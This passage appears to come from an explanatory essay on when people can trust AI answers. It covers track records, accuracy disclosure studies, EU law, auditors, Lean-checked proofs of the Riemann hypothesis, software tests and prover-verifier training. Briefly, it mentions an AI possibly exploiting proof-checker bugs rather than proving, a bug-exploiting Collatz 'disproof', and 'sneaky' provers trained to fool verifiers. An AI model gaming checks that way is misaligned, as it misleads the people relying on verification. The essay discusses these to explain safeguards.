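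Other philosophers resist limiting trust to people. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) points out that if people can trust only agents, it also becomes harder to say they distrust a machine. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2025) rejects both the view that all trust in AI is misplaced and the view that "genuine" trust applies to it. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) attributes trustworthiness to a whole network of people and systems.

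This dispute matters little when the only issue is whether an answer is right, since a correct diagnosis is just as useful from a system without goodwill. It matters more when deciding who is responsible. If a bank's chatbot recommends the funds that earn the bank the most, the customer's complaint is against the bank. Durán and Pozzi describe a worry that talk of trusting AI lets developers shift such blame onto their systems. A good track record can therefore justify relying on a system for a task, but to judge the system's purpose, people have to consider the company that runs it and the rules that bind that company.

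### Who reports the record

Few users can gather a long enough record themselves, so they depend on developers, testers and journalists to report one. They then have to decide whether to believe the report, and may go by how professional it looks, how sensible its method sounds or how reliable its authors have been. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025) argue in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* that public trust in generative AI is tied to trust in the media, universities and government.

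In economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of used cars, sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers who cannot spot a bad car (a "lemon") will pay only an average price, which drives good cars off the market. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 330 people in a similar position choose among AI systems. The participants judged ten skin images, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews. They could make each decision alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems.

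Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy figure for each. All the good systems had a high figure, but so did a third of the lemons. Those lemons were like a model that does well on a benchmark but badly in use.

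| Lemons among the ten systems | Handed to a lemon, no information | Handed to a lemon, accuracy shown | Expected if people pick any system with a high figure | Extra right answers per ten decisions when accuracy was shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The second and third columns cover only the decisions that people handed over. With six lemons, people used the figures about as well as anyone could. With three, they did even better, which the figures alone do not explain. With nine, even a system with a high figure was right only about 34% of the time on average. People should therefore have made every decision themselves, but they handed over a third.

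Accuracy figures therefore helped people choose between systems but did not measurably change how often they used one. Another 30 people were offered nine bad systems and one good one, with full information that always let them identify the good one. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people with no information. However, they used an AI for only 58% of decisions, although the good system was right far more often than they could expect to be on their own.

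The figures in this experiment were accurate, and a low figure always meant a low-quality system. But real developers can choose which results to publish. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers have an incentive to reveal favourable results and hide the rest, which is one argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets such duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with circumstances that could reduce it. They must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

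Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act, but it also applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before those dates.

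The Act requires developers to give accuracy figures to the bank or hospital that uses the system, not to the applicant or patient. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk, and its provider mainly has to make clear that people are dealing with an AI. The power to override a system may also achieve little by itself, since few testers of Claude Code refused a dangerous command.

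EU data protection law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A plausible explanation that did not reflect the real procedure would fail this legal standard.

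### Outside auditors

The United States has so far relied on promises from the companies. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a September 2026 accord in which six companies committed to independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six, now listed as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

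Users then have to decide whether to believe the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has a stake in the answer, but the question is fair, because companies that hire their own auditors can favour lenient ones.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. In a 2013 paper, they reported that assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings made the auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories also polluted less.

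Even an honest audit may not give users the track record they need. An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models and follows its own safety rules without learning how often a model misreads a scan or a contract. To rely on a model for those tasks, people need to know its error rate on each, preferably with enough data for others to repeat the analysis, as Waymo provides for its crashes.

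## Checking the answer itself

People don't need an auditor's report, or any track record, to accept an answer that they can check for themselves. This is most practical when an answer is much easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Finding these factors reportedly took him "three years of Sundays", but a patient person can do the multiplication by hand in an hour.

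Many claims have no such short check. Anyone can confirm a particular whole-number solution to an equation by substituting the numbers, but showing that an equation has no such solution takes a proof, however many numbers have been tried. A computer can now check a proof almost as mechanically as a person checks a multiplication.

### How a computer checks a proof

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but it usually has far too many steps, so they use programs called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

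Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A person or an AI then supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel accepts a next step concluding that 12 is even, but it rejects one concluding from the same two facts that 14 is even, because that doesn't follow from them, even though it is true.

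The kernel can check a step without information about where the argument is going, so it checks the millionth step the same way as the first. It rejects a proof that contains even one invalid step, no matter who wrote it.

Until recently, the hard part was writing proofs in this form. Hales reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

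### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that its other zeros are all complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and of a generalization, found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading that many pages at 80 a day would take more than eight years.

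The Lean community certified the proof the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

| Question | What the community found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It is the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had vetted |
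| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes to check the proof and another took just over three minutes, both on powerful computers.

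On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of both versions. Two builds of Lean's kernel and four other checkers accepted the shorter one.

Belief in the theorem therefore doesn't depend on Claude's track record. This proof would be just as valid if Claude had first produced a thousand failed ones. Belief in the theorem doesn't depend on Anthropic's honesty either, because people outside the company ran the checks, and it doesn't require anyone to have read the whole proof.

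Most people who accept the theorem have not run a checker, so they are trusting the people who did. But a false report would be easy to expose, because Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

### What people still have to trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people mean. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

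In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the function has no ordinary value there, but Lean still has to assign it a value. A number theorist can check this statement in a minute, although checking the underlying definition of the zeta function takes longer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so there is little reason to suspect that someone adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

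Other theorems are much harder to state. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. In a recent Lean proof of it, the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. In other cases the code plainly proves something else. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its results in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

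The proof also rests on axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof. Lean lets an author add new axioms or leave a gap by writing "sorry", so its reference manual recommends listing every axiom a theorem uses. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. Hales cites a 1997 result that mathematicians can translate standard set theory into a logic like Lean's, and can translate that logic back into set theory if they add some assumptions about very large sets. If these foundations turned out to be contradictory, many other theorems would be in doubt along with the Riemann hypothesis.

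The checker can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Developers had fixed nanoda's bug about a week before the report, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof.

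De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work as long as people keep them current. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Paulson created Isabelle, a rival system, though he says it has had such bugs too.

Lean's developers have since added a stronger safeguard, a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false theorem would now have to get past several quite different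 programs.

These safeguards matter more when an AI writes the proof, because it might look for a bug in the proof checker instead of a valid argument. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

Every checker runs on a computer that could malfunction. Comparator is one of the programs that match a proof to its intended statement. Its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the operating system and hardware among the things users must trust. But a random fault is very unlikely to produce the same wrong result on many different machines.

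### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but didn't give mathematicians an explanation they could follow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this result as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted ones. Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

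In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that solving a problem requires two kinds of proof, which used to coincide. A logical proof is one that a machine could check, and an intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. A theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether this is the right use of "solving". Someone using the Riemann hypothesis to estimate how many primes lie below a trillion only needs to know that it holds, while someone trying to prove a similar theorem needs the ideas from a proof.

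A readable paper published with a formal proof may not contain the argument that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI that translates a written proof into the formal language Lean may replace a faulty step with one that works. Lean then confirms the theorem, but the written argument may still be wrong.

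### Software tests

Most programs come with tests instead of proofs. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the program only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. A tester could try all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 without finding a mistake, but the program is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

The tests show what the program does for the years they cover. For any other year they are only a track record, which raises the reference-class problem of deciding which tested years are similar enough to count. The year 2100 looks much like 2096, but only 2096 is a leap year.

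A programmer could instead prove that the program meets its specification for every year. The attempt would expose the mistake only if the specification included the rule about centuries. A model that hasn't learned the rule might leave it out of the program, the tests and the specification, and then neither the tests nor the proof would reveal the mistake.

### Comparing an answer with its source

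When a model extracts facts from a document, people can check its answers against the text. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested which materials help most. The 162 participants judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible mistakes that the researchers had asked a model to write.

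One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The shares of right and wrong answers accepted are calculated from the other results, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
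| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with AI explanations clearly accepted more wrong answers. They also accepted more right ones. By these figures, d′ is between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, as interface B did.

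People had some reason to be more accepting, because the researchers had told them that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes wrote that a wrong answer was wrong.

The short passages cut checking time by more than a quarter with little apparent loss, but they may leave out something important. For answers that listed or summarized several points, people did best with the full article, though its advantage over the passages could be due to chance. The study also excluded people who barely used the material, so it doesn't measure how often people would check, only how well they do it when they check.

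Showing people where the evidence is on the page can also help them check an answer. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that does this for an AI's answers about a web page, and reports that people's accuracy in checking rose from 65% to 77%. But this kind of check shows only that the answer matches the page. If the page gives the wrong location for a study, a perfect extraction will repeat the error.

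### Reading the argument

If an argument has no formal proof and no source to check it against, people have to judge it by reading it. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems. Computers had confirmed a far longer proof in a day, but months of expert reading had not settled whether this one was right.

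Developers can try to train models to write arguments that are easier to check, as Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others at OpenAI did with school mathematics problems in 2024. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

Their method, a prover-verifier game, repeats three kinds of training. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect ones that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

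As training continued, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same method can also produce more convincing mistakes. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a drop known as the legibility tax.

Later work has tried to avoid this trade-off. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a trained verifier mainly to improve accuracy. The verifier grades written proofs, and the model learns to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them. A trained verifier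 can still misjudge a proof, so its approval is weaker evidence than a kernel's.

### Questions without a check

Many questions have no such check. Nobody can verify a forecast for next year until next year, and by then the result only adds to the forecaster's track record. On a question of judgement or value, such as whether a town should use a piece of land for housing or a park, people may never agree on what would count as a right answer. They can check the costs and the number of homes, but an adviser who gets every fact right can still weigh those facts badly.

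Even when an answer can be checked, someone has to spend time checking it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines AI-written study materials that a named expert checks before students see them, and notes that verification "relocates work rather than removing it". Relocating the work can still save a lot of time. If 200 students would each need half an hour to check a handout, and a lecturer can do it in an hour, the course saves 99 hours, but the students then have to trust the lecturer.

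An answer can also pass its check and be useless. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel would accept the one-line proof of equivalence. Similarly, a program that only has to return a list in alphabetical order could always return an empty list. Requiring it to return all the original items would prevent this, but whoever writes the specification has to think of that requirement.
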